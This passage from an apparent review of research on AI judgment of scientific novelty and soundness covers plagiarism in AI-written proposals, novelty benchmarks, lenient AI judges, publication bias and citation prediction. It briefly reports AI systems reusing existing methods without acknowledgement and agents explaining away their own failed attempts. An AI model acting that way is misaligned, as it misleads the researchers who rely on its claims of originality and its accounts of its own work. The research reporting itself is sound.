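Gupta and Pruthi also checked whether AI systems copy earlier work without being asked to. They gave 13 experts 50 research proposals and papers written by AI systems, and told them to assume plagiarism and look for the sources. The experts rated each document from 1, for completely original, to 5, for a method that matched one or two existing papers point by point. The researchers then asked the source papers' authors to confirm the high ratings. These authors confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for 24% of the documents. The share rises to 36% if it includes cases where the researchers could not reach the authors.

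One proposal was to measure a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". An existing paper used the same method but called the graph a "weighted adjacency matrix". Expert reviewers in an earlier study had not noticed the match, probably because their job was to rate the idea, not to look for its source. The software that generated most of the proposals also checked each one for plagiarism against the ten most similar papers it could find, but it rejected only about 1% of the proposals.

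Telling the experts to expect plagiarism may have made them too quick to find it. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the rating by two points or more, and the final figures include those corrections. A bigger limitation is that the experts did not examine any human proposals with the same suspicion, so the study shows that AI ideas often have unacknowledged sources, but not that this is more common than in people's ideas.

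Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, found a more basic failure in the AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. To check whether an idea is new, the system searches Semantic Scholar up to ten times, looks at up to ten results each time, and labels the idea novel if it finds no clear match. Beel and colleagues asked it for ways to make recommendation software use less energy. It labelled all ten of its own ideas novel, as well as two that the researchers had supplied and knew were not novel.

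One of the system's own ideas was micro-batching, a well-known technique for training models on small groups of examples. The training data of GPT-4o, the model behind the system, almost certainly covered it, but this did not affect the verdict. One of the ideas supplied to the system was e-fold cross-validation, a recent method for testing a model with fewer repeated runs. Beel and colleagues blame the system's reliance on keywords, but that can't fully explain this case, because Semantic Scholar had papers with the method's exact name.

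### A better search, stage by stage

Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, built a system to avoid such misses. It works as follows.

1. A language model turns the idea into keywords and likely paper titles, and searches for them. A separate search uses the whole text of the idea to find similar passages in papers. If the idea came from particular papers, the system also collects work related to those.
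2. A program converts the idea and each paper into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and keeps the 100 papers closest to the idea.
3. A language model ranks these by how well they match the idea's purpose, method, evaluation and area of application. The top ten go forward.
4. A language model compares the idea with the ten papers and decides whether it is new, guided by 15 examples that experts had labelled.

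The system counts an idea as new if it differs from every retrieved paper in at least one of these respects, or combines them in a new way. An idea will therefore look new if the search misses the one paper that matches it.

Shahid and colleagues tested what each stage added by running reduced versions of the system on 58 ideas that were not new. The system judged three of them correctly with keyword search alone and five with passage search alone. It got six right with both searches and the filter for meaning, and eight when a language model also ranked papers by general relevance. When the model instead ranked them by purpose, method, evaluation and application, the system got 52 right.

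That last jump is surprisingly large, since the two kinds of ranking agreed on about eight of the ten papers. The other two may often have included the one that mattered. But none of the 58 ideas was new, so a system that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The more detailed ranking might also have made the system reject good new ideas, and this test would not have shown it.

Shahid and colleagues also report that their system's agreement with experts was about 13% higher than that of the best earlier system. Both systems received the same ten papers, so the comparison tested only the final verdict, not the search. Their accuracy differed by one idea out of 32.

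### Where models beat specialists

Models are now better than most specialists at an initial search of unfamiliar literature. Mathematicians usually follow chains of references or try to guess the phrase another field would use. GPT-5 could start from the statement of a problem, read papers in several languages, and repeat the search for hundreds of problems that no specialist had time to look into.

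GPT-5 could also find work whose relevance specialists did not immediately recognize. In August 2025, the statistician Nikita Zhivotovskiy and colleagues asked it for results similar to their unpublished theorem about representing a large set of points by a few of them. It pointed to a paper from 2000 on decisions with several competing goals. The answer at first seemed irrelevant or invented, but when they worked through the paper's proof, they found that it dealt with nearly the same question in different terms. They then extended their theorem to improve on the older result in some cases.

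Specialists are still needed to decide whether an earlier paper contains the same idea. Feng and colleagues had to consult experts outside their team to settle which solutions were new. When Shahid and colleagues first had experts label ideas, the experts sometimes drew on their own knowledge of the field because the papers the search found were often not enough. The researchers then told them to judge only from those papers, which made the labels more consistent but excluded the knowledge that had been filling the gaps.

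Search has made it much less important for a model to remember which paper contains a result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified almost none of the disguised papers from memory but about half of them with search. Stored knowledge still matters for choosing what to search for and recognising the answer. In problem 515, a model that did not know the link between Erdős's function and subharmonic functions could have opened the right paper without realising it was relevant.

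## Deciding whether an idea is new

Even when a search finds all the closest earlier papers, somebody has to decide whether an idea differs from them enough to count as new. Almost every idea resembles something already published, so the decision depends on how much the differences matter.

*Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, overrated an idea's novelty. The idea was to have neural networks learn Green's functions, a tool for solving differential equations. The model had the abstracts of related papers and correctly wrote that the core components were well established, but it called their combination somewhat novel and gave the idea 3 out of 5. The expert reviewers' scores came to 1 because the method was already known.

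### A test that supplies the earlier work

The example comes from RINoBench, a set of 1,381 research ideas with novelty scores that Schopf and Färber (2026) built for *Is this Idea Novel?*. They started with 6,410 papers submitted to ICLR 2022 and 2023, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. About three reviewers had scored each paper's novelty. Schopf and Färber kept only papers whose scores all lay within one point of each other, averaged each paper's scores and converted the averages to a five-point scale. A language model then summarized each paper's problem, aim and method.

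On this scale, a 1 means that every aspect of the idea already exists, and a 2 means that the idea is a minor variation on existing work. A 3 means that it combines known approaches in a new way or applies them somewhere new. A 4 means that it has new aspects of its own, and a 5 means that it is highly innovative and might open up a new direction.

Each idea comes with about 25 abstracts of papers that the original authors cited, so the models did not have to find the earlier work. Seven models judged 277 of the ideas and explained their verdicts. The explanations rarely contained anything invented, and by Schopf and Färber's measure most models matched nearly 90% of the points that reviewers had made about earlier work. That figure may be too high, because the measure counts how many of the model's points agree with the reviewers, so a model that makes one correct point in two ways can get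 credit twice.

The verdicts were much worse. GPT-5 did best, with a macro-F1 of 17.2 out of 100, and no model correctly identified any idea in the lowest category.

### What guessing would score

Macro-F1 starts with a separate score for each category. Precision, *P*, is the share of ideas the judge put in the category that belong there. Recall, *R*, is the share of ideas belonging there that the judge put in it. The category's score is

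F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

and macro-F1 is the average over the five categories, so the rare ones count as much as the common ones.

The test contains 15, 60, 87, 81 and 34 ideas in categories 1 to 5. A judge who picks a category at random has a recall of 20% in each and a precision equal to the category's share of the ideas. For category 3, that share is 87/277, or 31.4%, which gives an F1 of about 24. The average F1 over all five categories is about 18.5, slightly above GPT-5's score.

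Macro-F1 heavily penalizes judges who avoid the extremes, so it also helps to look at the mean error, the average distance in points between a verdict and the reviewers' score.

| Judge | Macro-F1 | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the five categories | 18.5 | 1.44 |
| Random choice in proportion to the categories' sizes | 20.0 | 1.20 |
| Always "3" | 9.6 | 0.86 |
| Always "4" | 9.1 | 1.03 |
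| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.5 | 1.04 |
| GPT-5 | 17.2 | 0.93 |
| Always the nearer of "3" and "4" | 30.5 | 0.45 |

GPT-5's verdicts were closer to the reviewers' than random verdicts would have been, but answering "3" every time would have been closer still. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, got almost the same results as it would have by answering "4" every time.

The last row shows an imaginary judge who never uses 1, 2 or 5 but otherwise makes no mistakes. This judge would easily beat every model, so avoiding extreme scores explains only part of the models' failure. They also had trouble telling a 3 from a 4.

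Some of the fault may lie with the test. The ICLR reviewers scored novelty and significance together, and half of their scores concerned the novelty of the experimental findings, which a summary of the problem, aim and method may leave out. The scores were also averaged, so a fraction of a point can put an idea in a different category. Schopf and Färber did not ask other experts to judge the same summaries, so nobody knows how well human experts would do.

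### Looking for a hidden verdict

Schopf and colleagues gave RINoBench to six more models. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, but its macro-F1 was only 17.1, even though it matched about 80% of the reviewers' points about earlier work. Most ratings were again 3 or 4, and the models' mean errors were between 0.8 and 1.0. Schopf and colleagues concluded that models often have a more accurate estimate of an idea's novelty than their ratings show, and default to a safe rating in the middle.

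They tried to recover that view from inside open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect.

1. A model reasons in writing about an idea and the related abstracts. It sees descriptions of the five categories but not their numbers.
2. When the reasoning ends, a program copies the model's hidden state, the numbers that represent the text so far inside the network.
3. A simple statistical classifier, trained on other ideas with known scores, predicts the category from these numbers.
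4. The program adds the prediction to the model's text, and the model writes an explanation to go with it.

With this method, nine open models scored between 20.0 and 25.2, so all of them beat the direct answers of the larger commercial models. Fine-tuning the open models on scored ideas worked less well, which suggests that the gain came from more than seeing how ICLR reviewers use the scale.

The evidence for a hidden verdict is still weak. The nine models averaged 22.3, while random guessing in proportion to the categories' sizes would score 20.0. When the program copied the hidden state at the start of the reasoning, the average was 20.0, the same as chance. Scores also went up and down during the reasoning. For Google's small Gemma 3 4B model, they fell from 22.7 at the start to 16.3 a quarter of the way through, then ended at 24.4. Schopf and colleagues justified reading the state at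 the end by using scores on the test ideas themselves, which may have inflated the method's results. The classifier's mean error was 1.0 to 1.1, larger than the error from always answering "3".

Model size made little difference. Gemma 3 4B beat Llama 3.1 70B, which has more than 17 times as many weights and can presumably store much more of the literature. If these verdicts depended on wide knowledge, the larger model should have had an advantage.

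### Telling the best from the worst

Models do much better when the ideas differ more in originality. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, took papers from ICLR 2026 and used a language model to find where reviewers praised or disputed each paper's originality. They kept 154 papers that most reviewers called original and 145 that most called unoriginal, and dropped any paper on which a reviewer took the opposite view. The training data of all six models in the study ended before the submission deadline.

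The models read each abstract, with the experimental results removed, and decided whether the idea was new. Claude Opus 4.6 had a macro-F1 of 80.5, and the others scored between 60.7 and 75.2. Guessing would score about 50, because the two categories were almost equal in size. When the models compared an original idea with an unoriginal one from the same area, they picked the original one 80% to 87% of the time, counting ties as half right.

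This doesn't contradict the poor results on RINoBench, where 168 of the 277 test ideas are in categories 3 and 4. Sternlicht and colleagues left out the ideas in the middle and asked only for a yes or no. Their results show that a good model can separate ideas that reviewers agree are original from ideas they agree are not. People choosing between research proposals need less help with those ideas than with the ones in between.

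A model could also have scored highly on this test by recognising careful, well-planned work, without being able to judge whether an idea was new. The conference had accepted every paper in the original group, with ratings in the top tenth of its area, and rejected every paper in the unoriginal group, with ratings in the bottom tenth.

### How one sentence changes the verdict

Sternlicht and colleagues also tested the models on ideas written by AI. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a novel idea in each of the original papers' research areas, gave it no other help, and assumed the results would be less novel than the best human ideas. To check this assumption, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which idea came from the AI. The professor preferred the human idea in all 30, including 25 that the best AI judge had got wrong.

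One version of the judges' instructions stated that conference reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another asked only which idea was novel, without mentioning reviewers. GPT-5.4 picked the human idea in 93.5% of pairs with the first version and 40.9% with the second, and its verdict changed on more than half of the pairs. At least one of its two verdicts on each of those pairs must be wrong, even if the professor was wrong about every idea.

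The two versions set slightly different tasks, since the model predicts what reviewers thought in one and gives its own opinion in the other. GPT-5.4 may be good at predicting what reviewers reward but poor at judging what is new. The mention of a conference may also have prompted it to look for the abstract of a real paper. Writing style probably isn't the main cause, because the gap remained after Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote all the ideas in the same format.

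The effect differed for other models and other ideas. On pairs of human-written ideas, leaving out the reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by about 21. A researcher who tested both models only on human-written ideas would have thought GPT-5.4 the steadier judge, but it failed on AI-written ideas.

Whether one AI system appears to have more original ideas than another can depend on the instructions given to the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 with its own, it preferred the Opus ideas in 38% of pairs under one set of instructions and 67% under another. A developer could therefore reverse the result by changing the instructions.

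Instructions also change how strict a judge is. The standard prompt included several cautions, such as a warning against giving credit for trivial combinations of known methods. With these cautions, GPT-5.4 could separate original ideas from unoriginal ones fairly well, but it was too strict about how much novelty was enough. Its published scores imply that it accepted only about 70 of the 154 original human ideas, along with about 10 of the 145 unoriginal ones. Removing the cautions raised its macro-F1 by 10 points but lowered that of Claude Opus 4.6 by almost 7.

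### When AI judges AI ideas

Judging ideas too generously is the more common problem, especially when AI wrote them. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, gave models the earlier papers that had inspired a computer science paper and asked for five research questions. Judges then compared the best of the five with the paper's own question, which a language model had reconstructed from the text.

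Two experts assessed 50 of these comparisons without knowing which question came from GPT-5.5. One judged the authors' question less obvious in 78% of cases, and the other in 56%. The two AI judges did so in 8% and 18%. The method gives the generated questions an advantage with the AI judges, because it compares the highest of five scores with a single score for the authors' question. But the experts also saw the best of five, and they still chose the authors' question more often.

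The experts said that many of the generated questions were phrased as gaps in the literature but stayed too close to the papers the model had read. An AI judge may take a sentence about what earlier work did not address as a sign of novelty, but a model can easily write such a sentence when it has the earlier work in its prompt.

A much larger study found that AI judges are also generous outside computer science. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, had language models write hypotheses about the puzzles behind recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The papers' authors then rated the hypotheses, producing 25,139 usable sets of ratings. The AI judges gave nearly every hypothesis a score a little above the middle, while the scientists were often harsh. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores increased the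 spread of their ratings by only about a third of a point on a nine-point scale.

The AI judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than those of the papers' authors. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the AI hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 and the human ones 4.36. The scientists did not rate their own hypotheses, so there is no matching human comparison. They also knew that AI had written the ones they rated, which may have made them harsher.

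### How well people agree

Human judges are a less reliable standard than these comparisons suggest. Schopf and Färber discarded 45% of the ICLR papers because the judges' novelty scores differed by more than one point. The two experts in the study by Sinhahajari and colleagues agreed in only 60% of cases, although they could also declare a tie.

Bao and colleagues found that independent reviewers agreed 61% of the time on which of two submissions was better, based on reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When AI judges directly compared two hypotheses from the same study, they matched the scientist's view of which was more novel in 53% to 61% of pairs. The tasks differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a score in the low sixties may be respectable for ordinary pairs of ideas. A fairly small open model did better after Bao and colleagues trained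 it on the scientists' ratings, scoring 69% on novelty in biology and 64% in social science.

People also have trouble with ideas they recognize as new. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 medical researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals, out of 150, from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them. To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues had a librarian assign standard subject terms to each proposal, then calculated what share of the pairs of terms had never appeared together in the medical literature.

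Boudreau and colleagues found that a little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel fifth lost points. They controlled for the topic, the applicant's record and the proposal's length, among other things, but say they could not rule out that highly unusual proposals really are worse on average.

The researchers whose work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest from it. Because evaluators were assigned at random, expertise probably caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more of a proposal's faults. Language models show almost the opposite pattern, since they are trained on text about every field and still rate most ideas favorably.

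The scores also depended heavily on who was judging. Differences between the proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores. Ranking the proposals by their closest experts' scores, instead of by everyone's average, moved each one by about 32 places out of 150. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 50 places.

These results affect the AI tests too, because reviewers supplied the correct answers. If reviewers undervalue very unusual work, some of the most original papers never reached the top tenth of ICLR ratings, so Sternlicht and colleagues left them out. A model that matched the reviewers perfectly would also undervalue such work.

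### Whether more literature helps

If wide reading were enough for good judgment, giving a model more of the relevant literature should improve its novelty verdicts. Sternlicht and colleagues tested this by giving the same models the same ideas with and without five abstracts of related papers.

On single human-written ideas, the abstracts raised the macro-F1 of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 by about 6 points. They made no clear difference to Claude Opus 4.6 and may have slightly hurt GPT-5.1. The largest gain on any task was 16 points, for one model comparing human ideas with AI ones. More reasoning did not help more reliably than the abstracts did. Cutting the models' reasoning effort from high to low lowered their scores by at most 7 points, and GPT-5.4 judged single ideas better at low effort.

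Five abstracts may be too few, so Sternlicht and colleagues also let a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, search without a time limit. It scored 78 on a mixture of human and AI ideas, 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. They did not report its score without search, so we don't know how much searching helped it. All the searches excluded papers from roughly the six months before the conference deadline, when some of the closest earlier work may have appeared.

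The abstracts sometimes made the models' verdicts worse. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which GPT-5.4 consistently gave the right verdict without the abstracts and the wrong one with them. A defender of the strong claim could reply that the models had little to gain from the abstracts because they had already absorbed the relevant papers in training, but that would not explain why the abstracts did harm.

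In one case, the idea combined two techniques for measuring the distance between probability distributions. Without the abstracts, GPT-5.4 described the techniques as known but their combination as new, which was also the reviewers' opinion. The search then found one paper on each technique, and GPT-5.4 dismissed the idea as a direct combination of the two. In other cases, a single paper with a similar theme was enough for it to treat the rest of the idea as a small extension.

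A model could also overestimate how new an idea was. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had proposed a system that would learn about taste and smell from images, text, sound and molecular structure. GPT-5.4 at first called this a broad mixture of known components. After reading five papers that each covered only part of the idea, it decided that the whole was new. Its instructions were to judge novelty relative to the papers provided, which probably encouraged it to ignore what else it knew.

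Systems built to check novelty have a similar weakness. The checker by Shahid and colleagues, which searches widely and ranks what it finds, scored 56 on the human-written ideas when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The same model scored 74 with a simple prompt, no search and little reasoning, at less than a tenth of the cost. The checker's scores imply that it labeled about 105 of the 145 unoriginal papers as new. It labels an idea as new if the idea differs in one way from each paper it finds, and even a paper that reviewers consider unoriginal usually differs that much from earlier work.

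## Knowing which approaches have failed

An idea with no match in the literature may be new, or others may have tried it, failed and published nothing. Experienced researchers can often tell which. People who argue that wide knowledge gives AI early research judgment assume that a model could tell too, and could warn a laboratory before it spent a year repeating a failed attempt.

Because experiments are slow, researchers can learn about some failed approaches faster from a supervisor, who can comment on ten ideas in an hour. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, describes an experienced scientist's failed attempts as tacit knowledge, which spreads through mentoring and conversation but rarely through papers. A doctoral student can therefore read as widely as a supervisor and still be worse at recognizing approaches that will fail. Similarly, a language model learns only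 about failures that somebody wrote down.

### Where people record failures

Some papers report a null result as their main finding, meaning that an expected effect did not appear. More often, a failure gets a line or two in a paper about something that worked. Machine-learning papers often include ablations, tests that remove one part of a method to see whether it mattered. A thesis may describe an approach that its author's published papers left out. Forum posts and code repositories sometimes record failures, although an abandoned branch of code rarely comes with an explanation. Many other failures stay in laboratory notebooks, experiment logs and people's memories.

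Public documents can end up in training data. Bao and colleagues note that training data normally includes the full text of papers from the main preprint server for computing and mathematics. Private notebooks and logs are usually left out. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of solid electrolytes, materials that could improve batteries. Several groups may have tested the same family of materials and dropped it without publishing, and a model trained on the published papers would never learn this.

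Rejected papers are a partial exception. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) examined 24,900 submissions that ICLR rejected and found that 71% disappeared from the scholarly record. But the conference leaves submissions and reviews online, so models may have been trained on some of them, though a rejected paper does not always contain a failed idea.

Even published failures can be hard to find. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites evidence that authors tend to leave negative findings out of titles, abstracts and keywords, the fields that search tools scan.

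### How many failures go unpublished

Successful results are published more often than failures, a tendency called publication bias. In most studies of it, researchers have to guess which results are missing, but Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, started from a complete list of 221 survey experiments. An American programme had reviewed the plans for these experiments in advance and required samples large enough to detect an effect. About 60% of the studies with strong results were published, compared with 20% of those with null results.

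Researchers, more than journals, were responsible for the missing null results. They never wrote up 65% of them, and among the studies they did write up, the strength of the result made no significant difference to publication. Of 26 researchers who explained in detail why they had written nothing, 15 thought that a null result had no chance of publication. Two researchers later used smaller, less representative samples and published papers that supported their original hypotheses, so the literature includes those successes but omits the larger experiments that failed.

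The researchers' pessimism had some basis. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022), in *The Null Result Penalty*, found that economists rated studies with null results as less publishable and lower in quality than otherwise identical studies.

The bias may be much stronger in ordinary research. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used language models to extract data from about 100,000 political science articles. Fewer than 2% of the statistical articles reported only null findings in their abstracts. Briggs and colleagues estimate that a significant result is 10 to 100 times as likely to be published as a null one. This estimate depends on assumptions about how many null results exist, whereas Franco and colleagues could count them.

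Machine learning has a similar problem. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids and compared its speed with that of a standard method. Machine learning was faster in 76 of the articles and slower in four. But 60 of the 76 made the comparison unfair, for example by setting the standard method to a much higher accuracy, which slowed it down. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger standard methods, the standard method was faster in seven. Some failures therefore appear in the literature as successes, and reading more of it would only make a model more confident in the failed approaches.

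### One hundred attempts

Suppose researchers make 100 attempts at something and 20 succeed. If 90% of the successes and 15% of the failures are published, the literature contains 18 successes and 12 failures. A reader would see a success rate of 60%, three times the true rate.

Only the ratio of the two publication rates affects this result. Here a success is six times as likely as a failure to reach print, so

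published odds of success = 6 × true odds = 6 × 20/80 = 1.5

or three successes for every two failures. With the same true rate of 20%, other ratios give the following results.

| How much likelier a success is to reach print | Success rate in the literature |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 20% |
| 3 times, roughly what Franco and colleagues found | 43% |
| 6 times | 60% |
| 10 times, the low end of the estimate by Briggs and colleagues | 71% |
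| 100 times, the high end | 96% |

Given the ratio, a model could correct for it by dividing the published odds of success by six. That would show how often such projects succeed, but the model still couldn't identify most of the failures by reading, because 68 of the 80 are missing from the literature.

The lack of a paper can also suggest that an idea failed. Of the 70 unpublished attempts, 68 failed, so anyone who knew that somebody had tried an unpublished idea could be 97% sure that it had not worked. A model can seldom draw this conclusion, because an idea that failed in private looks the same in the literature as one that nobody has tried.

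Models should know most about popular dead ends. If five groups try the same approach, and each has an independent 15% chance of publishing its failure, there is a 56% chance that at least one does. A large replication in 2016 did not support ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply. Chauhan worries that AI systems will propose ideas like this, but a frontier model has almost certainly read about such a famous failure. Approaches that only one or two people have tried are a bigger danger.

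### Why an approach failed

A recorded failure can also mislead. Lee distinguishes between faulty experiments, sound experiments that found no effect, and cases where nobody can tell which happened. A bug or too little computing power can produce the same poor result as a bad idea. For decades, neural networks were poor at recognising objects in photographs, and many researchers gave up on them. A model trained only on those results would have advised against neural networks, but around 2012 larger datasets and faster chips made them the best method available.

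AI agents often fail in ways that reveal little about the idea they are testing. *RECLAIM* (2026) had agents try to reproduce results from machine-learning papers, then used a language model to classify what went wrong. In most failed runs, the agents had not tested the method fairly. For example, they ran the wrong experiment, measured the wrong thing, or could not get the software to work. If a laboratory recorded all these failures as evidence against the original methods, later agents would avoid methods that work.

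Finished papers often give too little information to tell whether an idea was bad or just badly tested. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues on hidden flaws in the work of AI research systems. Audits based only on the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. With records of how the system did the work, accuracy rose to 81.5%. Models learn about research mainly from finished papers, so they usually lack the records they would need to interpret a failure.

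### Judges that approve unsound plans

A model that doesn't know of an earlier attempt might still recognise a doomed project by noticing a flaw in the plan. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,099 research plans from papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026. The plans left out the papers' results, and 12 models judged whether each plan was sound, meaning that its experiments could properly test its hypothesis. Reviewers had given 641 of the papers good scores for soundness and the other 458 poor scores. One of the poorly scored plans was to replace a standard component of neural networks with the absolute-value function and test the change only on small images of handwritten digits.

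| Instructions to the models | Sound plans approved | Unsound plans approved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Reject unless clearly strong | 36.2% | 19.9% |

The strict instructions made the models harsher but no better at telling sound plans from unsound ones. The gap between the approval rates for sound and unsound plans was about 18 points with the standard instructions and 16 with the strict ones. GPT-5.4 was one of the better judges under the standard instructions, approving 75% of the sound plans and 35% of the unsound ones, but it rejected all 1,099 plans under the strict instructions.

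The reviewers had read the full papers, so their scores may reflect problems that nobody could have seen in the plans. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans from the same information the models had. On average, the models still approved about 65% of the plans that these experts considered unsound.

The published scores imply that human experts approved 58% of the plans that reviewers had rated sound and 8% of those rated unsound, a gap of 50 percentage points. The largest gap for any model on the same plans was 38 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

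AI systems still approved most unsound plans when they used the literature or had more weights. One system that grounded its judgments in the literature approved about 66% of unsound plans at its most balanced setting. Ho and colleagues compared Qwen models with 2 billion and 35 billion weights, and found that the larger model was a little better at telling sound plans from unsound ones but approved more of both. Approval rose from 72% to 93% for sound plans and from 69% to 81% for unsound plans.

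Models can detect gross errors. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound plans so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. But the test covers only part of what researchers want to know, because a well-designed experiment can test a hopeless idea, and none of the models had to recall whether anyone had tried the idea before.

*IdeaScientist* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. Two experts scored 50 AI-written proposals, and their scores had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The best three AI judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. This comparison slightly favours the AI judges, because averaging evens out each expert's quirks. A third expert who agreed with the other two as well as they agreed with each other would have had a correlation of about 0.63 with that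 average. Correlation also doesn't measure how generous a judge is. A judge who added two points to every score would have the same correlation but would approve many more bad proposals.

Models also rarely predict that something will not work. Bao and colleagues studied hypotheses and found that scientists predicted no effect in only 0.8% of papers, and that every model made this prediction much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where scientists had predicted no effect, none of the models did. Bao and colleagues suggest that publication bias in the training data may be one cause. Training models to please users might be another, but models without this training did not consistently predict more null results.

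### A laboratory's own record

A laboratory can avoid publication bias by giving a model records of all the laboratory's experiments, as Aschenbrenner expected AI companies to do. If one laboratory had made all 100 attempts in the earlier example, its model would have records of all 80 failures instead of 12.

Some of the best evidence that knowing about failures helps comes from chemistry. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues, who trained a model on failed syntheses that a laboratory had never published. The model chose conditions for making new compounds more successfully than experienced chemists did. In 2022, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues skewed a model's training data toward successes to match the published record, and the correlation between its predictions and the real outcomes fell from 0.78 to 0.49.

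Failures are most useful when successes are scarce. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on successful and failed reactions. Bisht and colleagues report that 22 successes and 748 artificially generated failures raised its accuracy from 52.9% to 58.6%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the 22 successes alone reached 54.9%. With 220 successes, however, ordinary fine-tuning did better than the method that used failures.

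AI agents also benefit from records of their own attempts. *LabBook* (2026) gave an agent 30 rounds to improve its solution to each of several problems, and varied how much of its own history the agent could use. The table shows the agent's final scores on a geometry problem and a delivery-route planning problem.

| What the agent could use | Geometry | Delivery routes |
|---|---|---|
| Its notes and a log it could search | 0.945 | 0.994 |
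| Its notes and its best earlier attempt | 0.899 | 0.794 |
| Its full history | 0.889 | 0.878 |
| Its notes only | 0.633 | 0.667 |

The agent did best when it could look up any earlier experiment, including those that went badly. Giving it the full history every time cost more than twice as much and did not improve the overall results.

A record of earlier attempts is useless if the agent never sees its contents. *Organon* (2026) describes a system that summarised earlier attempts by copying the first line of each report. That line was always the same, so later agents learned nothing from the summaries until the system detected and fixed the problem.

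The agent also has to know how far to trust each failure. *Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes an industrial system for improving recommendation software. The system labels every result positive, neutral or negative and drops types of ideas that keep failing. This saves computing, but a few faulty tests could rule out a good idea. As a safeguard, *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) proposes that a separate agent examine the files from each failed attempt and write the record, so that the agent that failed does not explain away its own result. The next agent must accept or reject each warning and give a reason that refers to how the attempt failed.

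All these improvements came from narrow records of particular experiments, which a model cannot get by reading more widely. Such records also help more with small decisions than large ones, because a laboratory can run thousands of experiments but start only a few research programmes. A laboratory that started ten programmes a year would need 77 years to collect 770 outcomes, the number of reactions that Toniato and colleagues used.

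## Ranking research directions

A laboratory that starts ten research programmes a year cannot wait decades to learn which kinds succeed, so it has to rank proposals on other evidence. Citation counts and the journal's reputation in its field are available for millions of published papers. Both are only proxies for research quality, but there is enough data on each to test a model's judgment and even to train it.

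### Two citation tests with different results

Models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did badly at predicting citation rates in *TastyBench*. Changing the question made no difference, whether the model was asked to advise a researcher on which project to pursue or was told that the researcher cared only about citations. Even with whole introductions and methods sections, which can reveal the results, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of only 0.525 with the true ranking.

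Models do far better on SciJudgeBench, a test from Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on 1,000 pairs after seeing only titles, abstracts and dates. The scoring is also stricter than usual. A judge sees each pair twice, the second time in reverse order, and gets credit only if it picks the more cited paper both times. Coin-flipping would score 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score zero. If a judge is right both times on a share *C* of the pairs and contradicts itself on a share *I*, then

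ordinary pairwise accuracy = *C* + *I*/2

so GPT-5.4's ordinary accuracy was at least 81.6%.

GPT-5.4 is newer than the models in *TastyBench*, but the choice of pairs probably explains more of the difference. The *TastyBench* papers all covered one narrow subject, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for language models. They appeared within three months of each other, and many must have had similar citation rates. In the main SciJudgeBench test, one paper in each pair had at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 32 more. Both papers came from the same category and period, but a category such as robotics contains both popular and obscure topics, so a judge can score well by knowing which topics are popular.

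In one example from Tong and colleagues, a judge they had trained compared a general algorithm for training language models with a technique for producing more varied training data. It correctly chose the algorithm, on the grounds that optimization methods last while data methods change quickly. That reasoning is sensible about the two topics, but it would have favoured any paper on optimization, regardless of quality.

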